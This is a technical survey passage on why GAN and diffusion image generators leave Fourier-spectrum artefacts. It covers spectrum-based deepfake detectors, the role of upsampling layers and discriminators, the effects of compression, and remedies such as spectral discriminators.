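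Durall, Keuper and Keuper (2020), in *Watch your Up-Convolution*, computed the reduced spectrum of each image and gave these curves to a support vector machine, a standard method for separating two classes. On a collection of faces 1,024 pixels wide, it classified every test image correctly after training on 16 labelled examples. It also made no errors on smaller faces from four different GANs. On single frames from videos with swapped faces, where the faces were often about 80 pixels wide, its accuracy was 85%.

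Dzanic, Shah and Witherden (2019), in *Fourier Spectrum Discrepancies in Deep Network Generated Images*, needed only two numbers per image. Let $\mathcal{F}(k,\theta)$ be the Fourier transform of the image at frequency $k$ and direction $\theta$, with $k$ scaled so that the highest frequency is 1. Their version of the reduced spectrum averages the strength of the waves, rather than their power, over all directions:

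$$c(k) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\int_0^{2\pi} |\mathcal{F}(k,\theta)|\, d\theta$$

They then fitted a simple curve to the tail of this spectrum, from $k_T = 0.75$ upwards:

$$c(k) \approx b_1 \left(\frac{k}{k_T}\right)^{b_2}$$

Here $b_1$ is the amount of fine detail at the start of the tail, and $b_2$ describes how fast that amount falls off. For photographs, $b_2$ was about $-4$ at first. A curve with that exponent drops to 32% of its starting height by the end of the tail, since $(4/3)^{-4} \approx 0.32$. Most of the generators had exponents between 0 and $-1$, so their curves were much flatter and kept at least 75% of their starting height.

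Dzanic and colleagues classified each new image by a majority vote among the five training images with the most similar $b_1$ and $b_2$. This was right for 99.2% of uncompressed faces 1,024 pixels wide, but only 88.8% of images 256 pixels wide. On the scale used for $k$, horizontal and vertical waves in a square image reach only 0.71, so everything in the tail is a fine diagonal pattern. This fits a later finding by Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing properties of synthetic images*, that generators have particular trouble with diagonal detail.

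In *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition*, Frank, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2020) kept the whole two-dimensional spectrum instead of averaging over directions. They applied the cosine transform, which is closely related to the Fourier transform, to faces from StyleGAN, a well-known GAN. The average spectrum of 10,000 generated faces had a grid of bright spots that was absent from real faces. A linear classifier, which can only add up its inputs with fixed weights, reached 75.8% accuracy on the pixels and 100% on the spectrum. The pixels contain the same information, but using it there takes a far more complex method.

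The fourth group (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019, *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*) trained an ordinary image classifier without specifying which features to look for. They used 720,000 images, half of them real and half from a single GAN, ProGAN. They randomly blurred and compressed some of the training images, then tested the classifier on ten other generators. In one version, average precision (a ranking score for which chance is 50%) ranged from 70.5% for a network that enlarges images to 99.6% for StyleGAN.

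Two of those ten generators, CRN and IMLE, had no discriminator, yet the detector scored about 98% on both. They were trained with a perceptual loss, which compares images by their features in a classifier, so they still had a learned critic, though it stayed fixed during training. The cues the detector learned from ProGAN were evidently not unique to adversarial training. They were probably not confined to the highest frequencies either, since the detector still recognised ProGAN images perfectly after blurring.

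### The last upsampling layer

A typical image generator starts from a small grid of numbers and doubles its width and height several times. Each doubling, or upsampling step, has to fill in the new pixels. One common method, transposed convolution, in effect puts zeros between the old values, then smooths the result with a small learned filter.

If a row has two pixels, both with brightness 5, inserting a zero after each gives 5, 0, 5, 0. This is an average brightness of 2.5 plus a fast wave that alternates between +2.5 and −2.5, although the original row had no wave. Copying each pixel instead gives 5, 5, 5, 5, with no fast wave. In general, inserting zeros copies the low half of the spectrum into the high half, and the filter then has to remove the copy.

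Durall and colleagues tested this on an autoencoder, a network that here shrank an image to half size and then reconstructed it. It learned only from the squared error between pixels, with no learned critic. Enlarging the image again by inserting zeros left too much power at high frequencies, whereas interpolation, which fills in new pixels from their neighbours, left too little. Even when they added a training term that penalised spectral errors, one 3-by-3 filter couldn't correct them. Three layers of 5-by-5 filters greatly reduced the errors.

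Chandrasegaran, Tran and Cheung (2021), in *A Closer Look at Fourier Spectrum Discrepancies for CNN-generated Images Detection*, disputed the conclusion of several earlier researchers that convolutional generators are inherently unable to reproduce high frequencies. They reasoned that a generator's earlier layers work on coarser grids, which can't hold waves finer than their own pixels. Those layers therefore can't be directly responsible for errors at the very highest frequencies, which leaves the last upsampling step as the remaining candidate.

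They therefore changed only this step in three GANs and kept the same discriminator architecture and training procedure. They trained 13 versions of each GAN on images of faces 128 pixels wide, for a total of 39 training runs.

| Last upsampling step | Runs | Result at the highest frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Inserts zeros | 15 | Error in all 15 |
| Copies or interpolates neighbouring pixels | 24 | Error avoided in 22 |

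Image quality, measured by FID, was similar or better. The change didn't work everywhere. In StarGAN, which alters features such as hair colour in existing photographs, smooth interpolation removed the error but plain copying did not. Chandrasegaran and colleagues therefore present their results as counterexamples to the claim that the error is inherent, not as a universal fix.

Chandrasegaran and colleagues also cast doubt on an earlier repair by Durall and colleagues, who had added a spectral penalty to several GANs and obtained nearly correct spectra. Durall and colleagues' published code also copied neighbouring pixels in the last upsampling step and followed this with three layers of 5-by-5 filters. Chandrasegaran and colleagues found that this architecture could produce similar spectra without the penalty. Because the earlier work changed both the generator and the loss, its results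 don't show which change corrected the spectra.

The objection is convincing for the tail of the reduced spectrum, but it doesn't apply to every spectral error. Frank and colleagues trained three versions of StyleGAN on images of bedrooms. All three versions filled in new pixels by copying existing ones, with different amounts of smoothing afterwards.

| Upsampling in StyleGAN | Linear classifier on pixels | Linear classifier on spectrum |
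|---|---|---|
| Copying only | 74.8% | 98.2% |
| Copying, light smoothing | 62.1% | 86.0% |
| Copying, heavier smoothing | 52.6% | 84.2% |

More smoothing made the images harder to detect, which supports the idea that upsampling is a cause. But the images were still detectable from their spectra, and a nonlinear classifier remained perfect on all three. These results are compatible with those of Chandrasegaran and colleagues because the measurements differ. Chandrasegaran and colleagues averaged over all directions, which can hide a few isolated peaks, while Frank and colleagues gave their classifier every frequency and direction separately. Similarly, Chandrasegaran and colleagues found nothing wrong with the reduced spectra of CRN or IMLE, yet the detector of Wang, Zhang and colleagues identified images from both.

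### Diffusion models as a comparison

Diffusion models make a useful comparison because the basic kind has no discriminator. During training, the network receives images with added noise and learns to predict the noise, with squared error as the loss. To make an image, it removes noise step by step. Any spectral errors in its images therefore can't be due to a discriminator.

*Towards the Detection of Diffusion Model Deepfakes* (Ricker, Damm and colleagues, 2022) compared five GANs and five diffusion models trained on the same set of bedroom photographs. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of real photographs, the best existing detector caught 99.7% of GAN images but only 25.7% of diffusion images.

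After retraining, detectors could recognise diffusion images almost perfectly, so these images contain detectable errors. The errors seem less specific to one type of generator than those in GAN images. At the same false-alarm rate, a detector trained only on diffusion images caught 94% of GAN images, whereas one trained only on GAN images caught 26% of diffusion images.

All five GANs produced images with a visible grid in their spectra, and four of the five also produced too much power at high frequencies. The four diffusion models that work directly on pixels produced almost no grid and too little power at high frequencies. Their networks also contain upsampling steps, so upsampling alone doesn't guarantee a grid.

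Ricker and colleagues suggest that the training loss causes the missing power. The last few denoising steps determine the finest details and are also the hardest to get right. A loss derived strictly from probability theory would give these steps a large weight, but developers usually weight all steps equally, or nearly so, because the images then look better. An error in fine detail therefore adds little to the loss. This low weighting resembles insensitivity in a critic, except that developers choose the weights and anyone can read them before training.

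This explanation is a hypothesis, since Ricker and colleagues did not retrain a model with different weights to test it. They did find that the shortage shrinks when the model takes more, smaller denoising steps, so part of the error depends on how people use the model after training.

They also followed the spectrum while one of the models was making images. The measure was the relative error

$$\frac{S_{\text{fake}}}{S_{\text{real}}} - 1,$$

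where $S$ is the power at a given frequency, so $-0.3$ means that 30% of the power is missing. Out of 1,000 denoising steps, the spectrum was closest to that of real images with about ten steps to go. At that point the images still contained visible noise. Noise and hair can have the same amount of power at high frequencies, so a correct reduced spectrum doesn't guarantee correct detail.

Latent diffusion models are a mixed case. They run diffusion on a compressed version of the image, and a second network, the decoder, turns the result into pixels. Developers trained many of these decoders with a discriminator. Ricker and colleagues tested a latent model and found both a grid and the raised high frequencies typical of GANs. They took this as support for the view that discriminators are responsible.

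But the decoder also enlarges the image, and this may explain the grid equally well. Corvi and colleagues compared three latent diffusion models in their 2023 paper. In two, the decoder enlarged the image by a factor of 4, and the spectrum had peaks at multiples of 1/4 cycle per pixel. In the third, the factor was 8, and the peaks were at multiples of 1/8. Anyone who knows the factor could predict the peaks' positions without measuring a critic. Training the same decoder with and without a discriminator would show whether the discriminator affects the peaks' strength.

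The spectra of images from other diffusion models don't differ consistently between models with and without a discriminator. Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues (2022), in *On the detection of synthetic images generated by diffusion models*, found strong peaks in images from GLIDE, which has no latent decoder, and from Stable Diffusion, a latent model, but only weak peaks in images from DALL·E 2. However, *DiffusionFace* (2024) reports that faces made by Stable Diffusion from text prompts had spectra among the closest to those of real faces. The images' subject matter and processing differed between these two papers, which may explain the disagreement.

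### Compression and biased datasets

Many early detection results came from unaltered generator output. Most images on the internet have been resized and compressed as JPEGs, which discards fine detail first. Even at a fairly high JPEG quality of 85 out of 100, the two-number classifier's accuracy fell from 99.2% to 83.9%. Hulzebosch, Ibrahimi and Worring warned in *Detecting CNN-Generated Facial Images in Real-World Scenarios* (2020) that detectors were not robust enough for practical use, particularly on images from unknown sources.

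Compression can also make a detector look better than it is. Cameras usually save photographs as JPEGs, while researchers often save generated images in lossless formats. A detector can then score well by recognising JPEG compression, without learning anything about generators. In a 2022 paper, Corvi and colleagues cropped, resized and compressed real and generated images in the same way, then tested detectors trained on ProGAN images. The scores below are averages over 12 generators. AUC is the chance that the detector ranks a random generated image as more suspicious than a random real one, so guessing would score 50%.

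| Detector | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|
| Based on the frequency spectrum | 75.2% | 52.7% |
| Best neural network | 92.8% | 90.8% |

The spectral detector lost almost all its ability to distinguish generated images from real ones. The neural network still ranked images well, but its accuracy at the standard threshold fell from 75.8% to 61.5%. We can't tell from these figures how much of the earlier performance came from the difference in file format, because the processing that removes this difference also destroys real traces of the generator.

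Generators can copy compression marks too. JPEG compresses images in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, which leaves a faint grid. Corvi and colleagues found this grid in images from two diffusion models trained on bedroom photographs that had all been JPEGs. The same types of model did not produce the grid when trained on a dataset in which it was barely visible. A tester who compared the generated bedrooms with uncompressed photographs would find a spectral error, even though the generator had reproduced its training data correctly.

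Later work has not removed these difficulties. The review *Methods and Trends in Detecting AI-Generated Images* (2025) repeats the concern about resized and compressed images, and *Synthetic Art Generation and DeepFake Detection* (2025) notes that whether a grid appears depends heavily on the diffusion model. *Deepfake Detection in Social Media* (2026) says that spectral traces survive mild processing but heavy compression can disrupt them. It also describes newer detectors that combine frequency information with features from large pretrained image models. The best-documented spectral traces come from generators that are now several years old. Because traces vary so much between models, these are weak evidence about what current generators leave behind.

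### Tracing a spectral error to its cause

The comparisons so far include generators with and without a discriminator, and both kinds can have spectral errors.

| Generator | Discriminator in training? | Typical spectral error |
|---|---|---|
| GAN, last step inserts zeros | Yes | Too much power at the highest frequencies |
| GAN, last step copies or interpolates | Yes | Usually none in the tail, but a grid is possible |
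| Simple autoencoder, inserts zeros | No | Too much power at high frequencies |
| Simple autoencoder, interpolates | No | Too little power at high frequencies |
| Diffusion on pixels | No | Too little power at high frequencies |
| Latent diffusion | Often, for the decoder | A grid, sometimes with too much power |

A spectral error alone does not prove that a discriminator has a blind spot. The position of the peaks can point to a particular upsampling factor, but an 8-pixel grid may come from either the decoder or JPEG files in the training data. Whether the error is an excess or a shortage is less informative, because quite different generators can have the same kind of error.

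When a GAN has the error, the generator tends to produce it and adversarial training did not remove it. The discriminator may have been insensitive to the error, or it may have responded while the generator was unable to change in the required direction, which corresponds to a very small entry in the matrix $JJ^\top$ from the previous section. Training may also have stopped too soon. Wang, Zhang and colleagues point out that nobody trains GANs to full convergence, so the discriminator can usually still tell the generator's images from real ones.

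Frank and colleagues tried to remove the spectral artifacts by adding a second discriminator that worked on the cosine transform and, separately, a spectral penalty. Both additions had no effect at low weight and made training collapse at high weight. The attempt was brief and doesn't rule out a better design, but it suggests that making an error visible to a critic is not always enough to remove it. Determining whether the generator or the discriminator causes the artifacts in a given GAN takes experiments that vary one while holding the other fixed.

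### Detectors as training rewards

A detector can also serve as a critic. *RealGen* (2025) describes a photorealistic text-to-image system that uses detectors of synthetic images as its reward model. Reinforcement learning adjusts both the image generator and a language model so that the detectors rate the output as less likely to be fake. The reasoning is that a more realistic image should have fewer artefacts for a detector to find, and *RealGen* reports that artefacts decreased and the images became more realistic.

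Once a detector supplies the reward, it is no longer an independent check. Its score can improve because the images have become more realistic or because they have lost only the artefacts this detector responds to. Human viewers, or a detector not used in training, would be needed to tell which has happened. Before training begins, a tester could measure which artefacts the detector misses.

A reward can similarly be based on visible faults. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces ArtifactReward, which uses a vision-language model to judge whether a picture contains unrealistic artefacts. The score is the probability that the model answers "no" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". For example, probabilities of 0.6 for "no" and 0.2 for "yes" give a score of 0.75.

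Before training with ArtifactReward, the researchers used it to monitor generators learning from existing reward models. None of those reward models raised the score meaningfully, so training on them did little to remove artefacts.

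## Why GAN discriminators leave faint high frequencies uncorrected

Simple detectors can find spectral errors that a GAN's discriminator should have removed during training. Three research groups examined discriminators in 2020 and 2021 to find out why, and each gave a different explanation. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *SSD-GAN*, argued that discriminators lose high frequencies when they shrink the image. Schwarz and colleagues argued that discriminators miss faint content at any frequency. Li, Xia and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring The Effect of High-frequency Components in GANs Training*, argued that discriminators rely too much on high frequencies.

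The cause affects what a forecaster should measure. If the cause is shrinking, a forecaster can predict the errors from the discriminator's architecture alone. If it is faintness, the forecaster also needs the strength of each frequency in the training images. If discriminators rely too much on fine detail, the forecaster should expect errors in coarse content as well.

All three explanations came after detectors had picked up the errors, so none began as a prediction. Schwarz and colleagues came closest to making one, because they tested the generator and discriminator separately and then checked whether the results held when the two trained together.

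### Losing detail by shrinking the image

A discriminator reduces an image to a single score by repeatedly shrinking it, usually halving its width and height each time. A smaller grid can't represent the highest frequencies. Blurring the image before shrinking it removes them. Without the blur, aliasing turns them into false low frequencies, as it also does in speech discriminators. Chen and colleagues concluded that the discriminator loses high frequencies either way, so training doesn't push the generator to get them right.

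To test this, they took 1,000 real photographs, changed the strength of the high frequencies in various bands, and gave the altered images to a trained StyleGAN discriminator. Its average output hardly changed unless the altered band was wide. They also trained an ordinary GAN on a single image, a chequerboard of 16 by 16 pixels. After 10,000 training steps, the GAN couldn't reproduce the pattern.

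However, shrinking doesn't have to erase a pattern. The imaginary portrait critic in the first section averaged the pixels before doing anything else, but real discriminators usually apply learned filters first. For example, a filter might subtract each pixel's right-hand neighbour from it and halve the result. If the row wraps around at the end, this filter leaves the fast wave +1, −1, +1, −1 unchanged. The network then sets negative values to zero, which gives 1, 0, 1, 0, and averaging neighbouring pairs gives 0.5 and 0.5. Without the wave, the result would be 0 and 0. The smaller row therefore shows that the wave is present, but not which pixels are bright, because −1, +1, −1, +1 also gives 0.5 and 0.5.

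The remedy that Chen and colleagues proposed also suggests that some of the information survives. They added a small classifier $C$, which judges from the reduced spectrum $\phi(x)$ whether an image is real, and combined it with the ordinary discriminator $D$:

$$D^{ss}(x) = \lambda D(x) + (1-\lambda)\,C(\phi(x))$$

They found that the gradient of $C$ made training worse, so they blocked it. $C$ therefore affects only how much each image counts in the generator's update. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the value they used, a generated image has a weight of $1/(D + C)$. If $D = 0.5$, an image with a poor spectrum ($C = 0.1$) has a weight of 1.67, and one with a good spectrum ($C = 0.9$) has a weight of 0.71.

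The direction of each update still comes entirely from $D$. Yet with this change the GAN learned the chequerboard, using the same generator and the same kind of shrinking in the discriminator. $D$ must therefore have supplied some information about the pattern before the change too, but apparently too little for ordinary training.

The remedy also improved FID (Fréchet Inception Distance), which measures how far generated images are from real ones, so lower is better. On bedrooms, it fell from 25.87 to 15.17 for a GAN called SNGAN. But preserving high frequencies is not enough to make a discriminator use them well. Chen and colleagues also tried shrinking the image without losing information, using a wavelet transform, which splits an image into one half-size image of local averages and three of local differences. This raised the FID on bedrooms to 148.05. They suspect that keeping all the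 fine detail, including noise, made it harder for the discriminator to learn what the images showed.

### Separating frequency from strength

High frequencies in photographs are almost always faint, so a test on photographs can't show whether a discriminator misses them because they are high or because they are faint. Schwarz and colleagues therefore made artificial images whose spectra had two equally strong peaks, at about 10% and 80% of the highest possible frequency, with very little power between them. A discriminator that misses high frequencies should have trouble with the peak at 80%, while one that misses faint frequencies should get both peaks right and the gap between them wrong.

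They also removed the generator. They took ten training images, gave each its own label, and set up ten grids of adjustable pixels. The discriminator's gradient changed these pixels directly, while the discriminator trained as it would in a GAN. Errors in the final pixels therefore point to the discriminator's training signal. The images were 64 pixels wide, and the discriminators shrank them in one of three ways, except for a fully connected one that did no shrinking and was included for comparison.

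Both peaks appeared at about the same speed with every method of shrinking, and the errors remained where the power was low. A similar test used a photograph and a copy filtered to remove most of the coarse content, which made the low frequencies the faint ones. The discriminator had trouble with the high frequencies in the original and with the low frequencies in the copy. These results are strong evidence that discriminators are not generally insensitive to high frequencies.

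But Chen and colleagues were right that shrinking does damage. The table gives the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of the final pixels in decibels. Higher is better, and a gain of 20 decibels means the typical error is ten times smaller.

| How the discriminator shrinks the image | Two-peak images | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 16.3 | 25.4 |
| Blurring, then averaging | 23.3 | 24.2 |
| Filters that skip every other pixel | 23.3 | 25.5 |
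| No shrinking | 26.2 | 28.1 |

The chequerboard is harder to explain, since it is a strong pattern that an ordinary GAN failed to learn. One possible reason is its frequency, which is the highest an image can hold and well above the peak at 80%. Another is that Chen and colleagues' generator enlarges images by interpolation, which tends to suppress fine detail.

### Why faint errors cost so little

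A squared loss adds up the squared errors of all the pixels. By Parseval's theorem, the same total can be computed from the frequencies:

$$\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} |e_n|^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} |E_k|^2$$

Here $e_n$ is the error in pixel $n$, and $E_k$ is the error at frequency $k$. Only the absolute size of each error counts, not its size relative to a real image's content at that frequency.

| | Coarse wave | Fine wave |
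|---|---|---|
| Amplitude in the real image | 1 | 0.001 |
| Relative error in the generated image | 0.1% | 100% |
| Absolute error | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Squared error | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |

A generator is penalized no more for making the fine wave's amplitude twice what it should be than for getting the coarse wave's amplitude wrong by a thousandth. A detector that measures relative power would easily catch the error in the fine wave. A loss on the logarithm of the power would also be much larger for that error. Doubling the amplitude multiplies the power by 4, which gives a loss of $(\ln 4)^2 \approx 1.9$, while the error in the coarse wave gives only about 0.000004.

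This argument is exact for a squared loss, but a discriminator is a trained network. In theory, faintness should not matter to it, because the ideal discriminator $D^*$ depends only on how common an image is among real and generated samples. If every generated image had a faint mark that no photograph has, $D^*$ would identify them all as generated.

In practice, a discriminator's score can change only so steeply. Schwarz and colleagues used a common method that penalizes the squared gradient of the score at real images. To respond as strongly to a pattern of amplitude 0.001 as to one of amplitude 1, the discriminator would need a gradient 1,000 times as steep in that direction, which would make the penalty there a million times as large. SNGAN limits steepness in a different way. These limits may explain why discriminators are insensitive to faint patterns, and comparing discriminators trained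 with weak and strong penalties would test this.

### Evidence that discriminators rely on high frequencies

Li and colleagues split images 32 pixels wide into coarse and fine parts, then combined the coarse part of a real image with the fine part of either another real image or a generated one. SNGAN's trained discriminator consistently gave lower scores to the composites with generated detail. Splitting and recombining the images can't explain the difference, because both kinds of composite were made that way.

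In some examples, the discriminator rated an image's fine detail alone the same as the whole image. It rated the coarse part differently, although the coarse part looks much more like the original to a person. Li and colleagues concluded that the discriminator uses fine detail as a shortcut. Training then pushes the generator to correct details that are hard for it to produce, and it learns coarse content less well.

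Their remedy was to filter out the highest frequencies of both real and generated images before they reached the discriminator. On faces 128 pixels wide, this lowered SNGAN's FID from 12.46 to 7.17. Li and colleagues combined this remedy with Chen and colleagues', filtering only the images that went to the ordinary discriminator. The combination worked better than either remedy alone, even though the two seem to conflict, since Chen and colleagues had wanted to make the discriminator more responsive to the spectrum.

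| Training method for SNGAN on small photographs | FID |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20.05 |
| High frequencies filtered out | 18.54 |
| Spectral weighting from *SSD-GAN* | 16.73 |
| Both | 15.40 |

A lower FID doesn't prove that fine texture improved. Chen and colleagues point out that the network behind FID also shrinks its input and loses some high frequencies. The gains could come mostly from better coarse content, as Li and colleagues expected.

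The three groups also measured different things. Chen and colleagues changed the strength of fine detail in real photographs, where it is already faint. Li and colleagues inserted fine detail that a generator had produced, which may contain much larger errors. The discriminator can respond to those errors and still ignore a small change in natural detail.

Whether a pattern counts as high frequency also depends on the size of the image. Khayatkhoei and Elgammal (2020), in *Spatial Frequency Bias in Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, give the example of a bird whose feathers alternate between white and black 64 times across the picture. This pattern has the highest possible frequency in an image 128 pixels wide, but only an eighth of the maximum in one 1,024 pixels wide. In the small photographs used by Li and colleagues, the fine part can therefore include edges that a person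 would easily notice.

Most of the results are consistent if discriminators respond to strong errors at any frequency. Training would then reduce an error until it became too faint to affect the score, and a detector could still find what was left. Chen and colleagues' claim fails only in its strictest form, that shrinking hides high frequencies however strong they are. Running all three tests on one discriminator at several stages of training would test this better than comparing results from different GANs. The disagreement has continued, and *DisCoPatch* (2025) builds on the view that GAN discriminators focus too much on high frequencies.

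### The generator as a rival cause

Schwarz and colleagues also tested generators without a discriminator. Each generator learned to turn each of ten random inputs into a particular image, with squared pixel error as the loss. The generators differed only in whether they enlarged their internal images by bilinear interpolation, copying, inserting zeros, or reshaping, which rearranges values from several channels into neighbouring pixels.

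| Upsampling | PSNR, two-peak images | PSNR, faces | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear interpolation | 21.1 | 34.9 | Too little fine detail |
| Copying | 30.7 | 40.9 | Fine detail learned late |
| Inserting zeros | 38.6 | 42.4 | Chequerboard |
| Reshaping | 38.6 | 42.3 | Chequerboard |

When Schwarz and colleagues added a loss on the logarithm of the reduced spectrum, the generators that upsampled by inserting zeros or reshaping learned to remove the excess at the highest frequencies. Their later filters could already have removed it, but the squared loss penalised it only weakly. The generator with bilinear interpolation benefited less, which suggests that a strong tendency to leave out detail is harder to correct. In these tests, a chequerboard appeared only when the generator tended to produce it and the loss barely penalised it.

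Khayatkhoei and Elgammal put more of the blame on the generator. They proved that the frequencies in a small filter are tied together. If a filter is $k$ pixels wide and works on a grid $d$ pixels wide, two diagonally adjacent frequencies in its spectrum have a correlation of

$$\frac{\sin^2(\pi k/d)}{k^2 \sin^2(\pi/d)}$$

For a filter 5 pixels wide, this is 0.23 on a grid of 8 pixels and 0.995 on a grid of 128. The generator's last layers, which produce the finest detail, work on the largest grids, so a filter there can hardly change one frequency without changing its neighbours.

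Researchers tested the effect by swapping the high and low frequencies of every training image, which they did by flipping the sign of alternate pixels in a chequerboard pattern. The swap loses no information, and they undid it before computing FID, but StyleGAN2's FID on faces still rose from 6.08 to 343.57. They then added the same swap as a fixed last step of the generator, so that its earlier layers could make ordinary faces, and the FID fell to 7.17. The discriminator received swapped images in both cases, so they concluded that the bias lies mainly in the generator.

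The experiment shows that a discriminator can guide a capable generator towards strong high frequencies, which agrees with the two-peak test. But because the swap had made the high frequencies the strong ones, the experiment doesn't show whether the discriminator can correct the faint high frequencies of ordinary photographs.

### A second discriminator for the spectrum

*Spectral Distribution Aware Image Generation* (Jung and Keuper, 2021) tested this by keeping the generator the same and adding a second discriminator. This discriminator computes an image's reduced spectrum, then uses a single layer to estimate whether the image is real. It needs only about $n/\sqrt{2}$ parameters for an image $n$ pixels wide, or 47 for a width of 64. The generator learns from the average of the two discriminators' losses.

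Durall and colleagues earlier penalised each generated image for departing from the average spectrum of real images. Jung and Keuper objected that real spectra vary, and found that face photographs fall into two groups according to their power at the highest frequency. A discriminator can learn this variation, whereas a penalty on distance from the average pushes every image towards the same spectrum.

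They measured success with a cloaking score, $1 - 2\,|\text{accuracy} - 0.5|$, where the accuracy is that of a linear classifier trained on the spectra. The score is 1 if the classifier can only guess and 0 if it is always right. For LSGAN, a simple GAN, on faces 64 pixels wide, the second discriminator raised the score from 0.04 to 0.86 and left the FID at 15.5. The generator had the same layers in both runs, so it could already produce much better spectra, but the ordinary discriminator had not given it the signal to do so.

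The improvement was smaller for larger images. At 256 pixels, LSGAN's cloaking score rose from 0.00 to 0.46, and a detector retrained on the new images still classified 77% to 82% of them correctly. For StyleGAN2 at 1,024 pixels, the score rose only from 0.09 to 0.24, while FID worsened from 2.73 to 3.33.

This critic's formula shows that it has a blind spot, because very different images can have the same reduced spectrum. The row 9, 4, 3, 4 from the first section has an average of 5, a slow wave with power 4.5 and a fast wave with power 1. Moving only the slow wave one pixel to the right gives 6, 7, 6, 1. The brightest and darkest pixels now have different positions and values, but the average and both powers are unchanged. Many more such changes are possible in a photograph, because an image 64 pixels wide has 4,096 brightness values, while its reduced spectrum is a curve of only 46 numbers.

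Schwarz and colleagues found this weakness in their test with ten images. Adding the spectral discriminator made the spectra much more accurate, but some reconstructed images looked worse. A fully connected discriminator on the complete Fourier transform, which also records where each wave lies, gave nearly perfect faces with a PSNR of 46 to 54, but such a network is practical only for small images. A convolutional network on the same transform reached only 25 to 28, probably because it also shrinks its input.

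### From isolated tests to full training

Schwarz and colleagues then trained complete GANs, first a smaller version of PGAN (2017) and later StyleGAN2. They judged the spectra with the two-number classifier from the previous section, but used a stronger method to separate the classes. An accuracy of 50% would be no better than chance.

| GAN and images | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | FID before | FID after |
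|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGAN, faces, 64 pixels | 72% | 62% | 31.0 | 31.0 |
| PGAN, cats, 128 pixels | 88% | 62% | 106.1 | 114.6 |
| StyleGAN2, cats, 256 pixels | 92% | 80% | 6.5 | 8.4 |
| StyleGAN2, dogs, 512 pixels | 92% | 66% | 7.4 | 12.1 |
| StyleGAN2, faces, 1,024 pixels | 99% | 94% | 2.8 | 3.1 |

"After" means after adding the spectral discriminator. The added discriminator made generated images harder to detect in every case, as the isolated test had suggested, but FID usually got worse. The change for StyleGAN2's faces is small, because the classifier was tested on about 200 images, so five percentage points is about ten images.

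The dog images show how a generator can exploit the spectral discriminator. During the extra training, StyleGAN2 corrected the spectrum mostly by changing the background, where Schwarz and colleagues found new artefacts. The reduced spectrum doesn't record where in an image the power is, so changing the background can be enough to pass the spectral discriminator. Both the formula and the ten-image test had shown this ambiguity before the full training. Forecasting therefore partly succeeded, although nobody had predicted that the background would change.

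The isolated tests also predicted which remedies would work best. With ten images, the weighting method from *SSD-GAN* and a discriminator working on wavelets had improved the spectrum only slightly. In full training on faces, the classifier's accuracy rose from 72% to 73% with both methods. On cats, they lowered it from 88% to 77% and 74% respectively, while the spectral discriminator lowered it to 62%. With SNGAN, the wavelet method nearly matched the spectral discriminator, at 59% compared with 58%. But the spectral curves showed a clear advantage for the spectral discriminator, so the two-number classifier can make a remedy look better than it is.

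One prediction, about StyleGAN2, failed. StyleGAN2 uses bilinear interpolation, which had produced too little fine detail in the generator test, so it should have had a shortage at high frequencies. Instead, its spectrum has a peak at the very highest ones. The spectral discriminator removed the peak for dogs but not for cats or faces. The test had correctly measured one component's tendency, but that tendency didn't determine what the whole generator would do, so some other part of StyleGAN2 must produce the excess. Chandrasegaran and colleagues also found two exceptions among their 24 runs with copying or interpolation.

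Whether a peak appears at all depends on the order of the calculation. Schwarz and colleagues averaged the power of many images and then took the logarithm, while Jung and Keuper took the logarithm for each image and then averaged. The peak was pronounced only with the first method. Suppose nine images have a power of 1 at the highest frequency and a tenth has a power of 1,000. The average power is about 101, whose base-10 logarithm is 2.0, but the average of the ten logarithms is only 0.3. A few images with strong artefacts could therefore produce the peak, so anyone making a forecast should specify whether it concerns the typical image or the average power.

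### Discriminators in recent image generators

Many current image generators use a discriminator to train only part of the model, such as the decoder of a latent diffusion model. *VIVAT* (2025) notes that adversarial training can reduce a decoder's blur but often introduces artefacts. *Beyond Spectral Peaks* (2025) found peaks in the average spectra of images from every generator in a recent collection. It also notes that just passing an image through a generator's encoder and decoder can leave similar traces.

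Some developers now build discriminators on image networks trained for other purposes, such as DINO, which learned general visual features without labels. *Accelerating Diffusion Decoders via Multi-Scale Sampling and One-Step Distillation* (2026) uses DINO features to train a single-step decoder, arguing that they give better gradients than an ordinary convolutional discriminator. *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025) reports that a DINO discriminator stopped the decoder from producing "adversarial patches".

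A forecaster can calculate that discriminator's resolution limit before training. It resizes every image to 224 by 224 pixels, a grid that can hold at most 112 cycles across its width. An image 256 pixels wide can contain 128 cycles, and one 512 pixels wide can contain 256. The discriminator can't correctly judge detail finer than 112 cycles per image width, however long it trains. The decoder also learns from a pixel-by-pixel loss, but faint errors add little to it.

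Other developers target fine detail separately. *FW-GAN* (2025), which generates handwriting, adds a discriminator that receives only the three fine-detail parts of a wavelet transform. *Improved Training Technique for Shortcut Models* (2025) addresses blurred texture in generators that need only a few steps by computing the loss on wavelet bands. But if a standard wavelet transform preserves total power, splitting the image into bands doesn't change a squared-error loss, because the squared error over all bands equals the squared error over the pixels. In that case, the loss must also give the faint bands more weight or measure their errors differently.

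The clearest recent evidence that a discriminator can restore fine detail comes from diffusion models that work directly on pixels. In *Adversarial Training for Pixel Diffusion*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) continued training a finished model, DeCo, with and without a discriminator built on DINO features. They described each spectrum by an exponent $\alpha$, where power falls as $f^{-\alpha}$ with frequency $f$. Real photographs had an exponent of about 2.19, so power falls by a factor of about 155 when frequency increases tenfold. The exponent was 2.59 without the discriminator (a factor of 389) and 2.24 with it (a factor of 174). FID also improved, from 33.27 to 28.59.

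The discriminator did more than sharpen the images. When Lin and colleagues applied an ordinary sharpening filter until the exponent was about the same, FID improved only to 32.3. But the exponent describes a spectrum's general shape and could miss a narrow peak, so the result shows that a discriminator can correct a broad shortage of fine detail, but not that it removes every faint artefact.

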